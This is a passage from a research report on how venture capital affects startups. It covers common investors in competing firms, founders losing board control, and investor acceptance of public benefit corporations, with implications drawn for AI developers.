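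The change in the law is a better test than a simple comparison because it did not depend on which startups were promising. In *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, Grennan and Lowry (2024) are therefore optimistic that shared knowledge will make startups more resilient and innovative.

### Why both results can be right

The studies compared different startups and measured different things.

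| Study | Startups that did worse | Startups that did better | Worry about shared investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pahnke and colleagues | Those the shared investor favored less | Those located closer to the investor than their competitors | Supports it |
| Li, Liu and Taylor | Those behind a competitor | Those ahead, which kept their funding | Supports it for the company behind |
| Eldar and Grennan | None on average | Those in the same industry and portfolio | Goes against it |
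| Leccese | Most of those the fund backed first | Those it backed later | Supports it for earlier investments |

The average outcome can improve while some companies do worse. Suppose a fund owns parts of two startups that each have a 30% chance of success. It moves money and advice from one to the other, and their chances become 20% and 50%. The average rises from 30% to 35%, which would look like a benefit in Eldar and Grennan's data. Li, Liu and Taylor would notice the startup whose chance had fallen. Sharing information can have a similar effect, because a fund may help one company by passing on another's secrets.

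The economist Mario Leccese found that technology startups backed by a fund already invested in their business area raised more capital than startups that shared no investor with a competitor, and were more likely to get another funding round. The companies the fund had backed first were worse off, unless the competing investment came in the same year, in which case they benefited. Pahnke's team also found that sharing an investor was associated with 34% fewer approvals for startups the investor had backed before their competitors, and had no clear effect on the others. That difference was not statistically significant in their fullest model. If AI follows the same pattern, a fund's investment in competing companies is more likely to hurt the one it backed first than the one it backed later.

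A startup can also succeed financially without staying independent. If it drops its original project at an investor's suggestion and sells itself to a larger company two years later, the sale counts as a successful exit. By that measure, Character.AI's investors did well from the deal with Google. None of these studies measured whether founders could still pursue their original plan.

Leading AI developers meet several of the conditions under which Li, Liu and Taylor found the strongest effects. There are few of them, their technologies are similar, and their research is extremely expensive. But they are valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, so most funds own only small stakes, and developers that investors compete to fund can replace a fund that stops paying. A smaller developer that has fallen behind, and whose lead investor also owns part of the leader, would be much more exposed.

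### How founders lose the board

*Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) follows the boards of 7,201 American startups from the first venture round onward. It combines regulatory filings with a commercial database and covers 2002 to 2017.

At the first funding round, the average board had 3.6 members, and founders or executives usually held the majority. After the second round, the typical board gained an independent director, someone affiliated with neither the founders nor the investors, who could break a tie between them. Ewens and Malenko found that such directors were particularly common where conflicts between founders and investors were more likely. In later rounds, investors took control of most boards.

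An investor majority on the board is a normal result of raising money repeatedly, which supports the worry that founders can lose control through votes. The pattern is weaker evidence about investors with ties to competitors, because funds without such ties also gain seats. Seat counts also leave out protective provisions, which investors can use to block a founder who still has a majority, and weighted votes like Mira Murati's.

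Founders kept more control when capital was abundant, according to *Board Dynamics over Startup Life Cycle*, a summary from the European research network ECGI. This fits the unusual terms AI founders have obtained since 2024. It also implies that future founders may not get such terms if investors become more cautious, and the fall in AI shares in late 2026 could make that happen sooner.

Research on drug startups suggests how investors use their influence. *How Does Venture Capital Shape Biotech Innovation?*, a ProMarket article by Xuelin Li, describes a study she conducted with three colleagues, which found that specialized venture firms led startups to concentrate on fewer products. One startup, Acerta, had planned to develop its drug acalabrutinib for autoimmune diseases, but its investor pushed it to put cancer first. The same investor had backed a competing cancer drug.

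The pressure was strongest when a fund neared the end of its term, because venture funds usually aim to return their investors' money within ten years. An AI developer that wants to spend many years on one safe system could therefore come under more pressure as the end of the fund's term approaches, even if its investors agreed with the plan when they bought their shares. Founders who controlled the votes could refuse, but they would still need someone to buy the fund's stake.

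### Whether a public mission puts investors off

Founders might avoid turning their company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) for fear that investors will refuse to fund a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021), an early study of venture investment in PBCs, found that investors were coming to accept them. It argued that PBC status might be only a secondary factor in investors' decisions. Dorff and colleagues expected such investment to remain confined to small, new companies in the medium term, but investors have since funded OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both large PBCs.

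Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, used a much larger sample, comparing every PBC registered in Delaware through 2024 with ordinary startups there. Among companies founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, twice the 5.6% of other startups. The gap narrowed to 2.9 percentage points when the researchers left out companies that had become PBCs after they were founded, and to 2.1 points when they also ignored rounds that included impact investors, who seek social benefits as well as profit.

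PBCs also raised slightly more per deal, $20.3 million on average compared with $18.8 million. Investments in them were more likely to end in a stock market listing than the same investors' other deals. None of the venture-backed PBCs that went public had converted to an ordinary corporation before or around its listing. So there is no sign in these figures that investors demand a discount for the mission. But the comparison covers deal sizes and outcomes, not whether investors in PBCs ask for stronger vetoes or more board seats.

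Investors also often allow a startup to become a PBC after they have bought shares. The researchers found 372 venture-backed companies that had converted to PBCs. Nearly 80% did so in the same quarter as their first venture round or later, when investors could usually have blocked the change. But the data include only completed conversions, so a startup whose investors refused would appear as an ordinary corporation.

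Investors may accept public benefit corporations (PBCs) because they share the mission, or because they think the status changes little. To distinguish between these explanations, Chen and Mezzanotti studied more than 20 states that restricted public pension funds from considering social goals in their investments. Pension funds supply a large part of venture funds' money. After a state adopted such a rule, the share of its venture deals that went to PBCs fell by roughly 70%. Venture firms also became 13 percentage points more likely to invest in a PBC in a given year after raising a fund with a stated social aim. Neither change should have had much effect if nobody cared about the status.

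A mission can thus attract investors who are less likely to oppose it, which suggests that venture capital and a public purpose can be compatible. But the supply of such money depends on politics and on what the funds' own investors want. It is also small compared with what a leading AI developer spends, so most of the billions the developer needs have to come from investors who expect the mission to be profitable.
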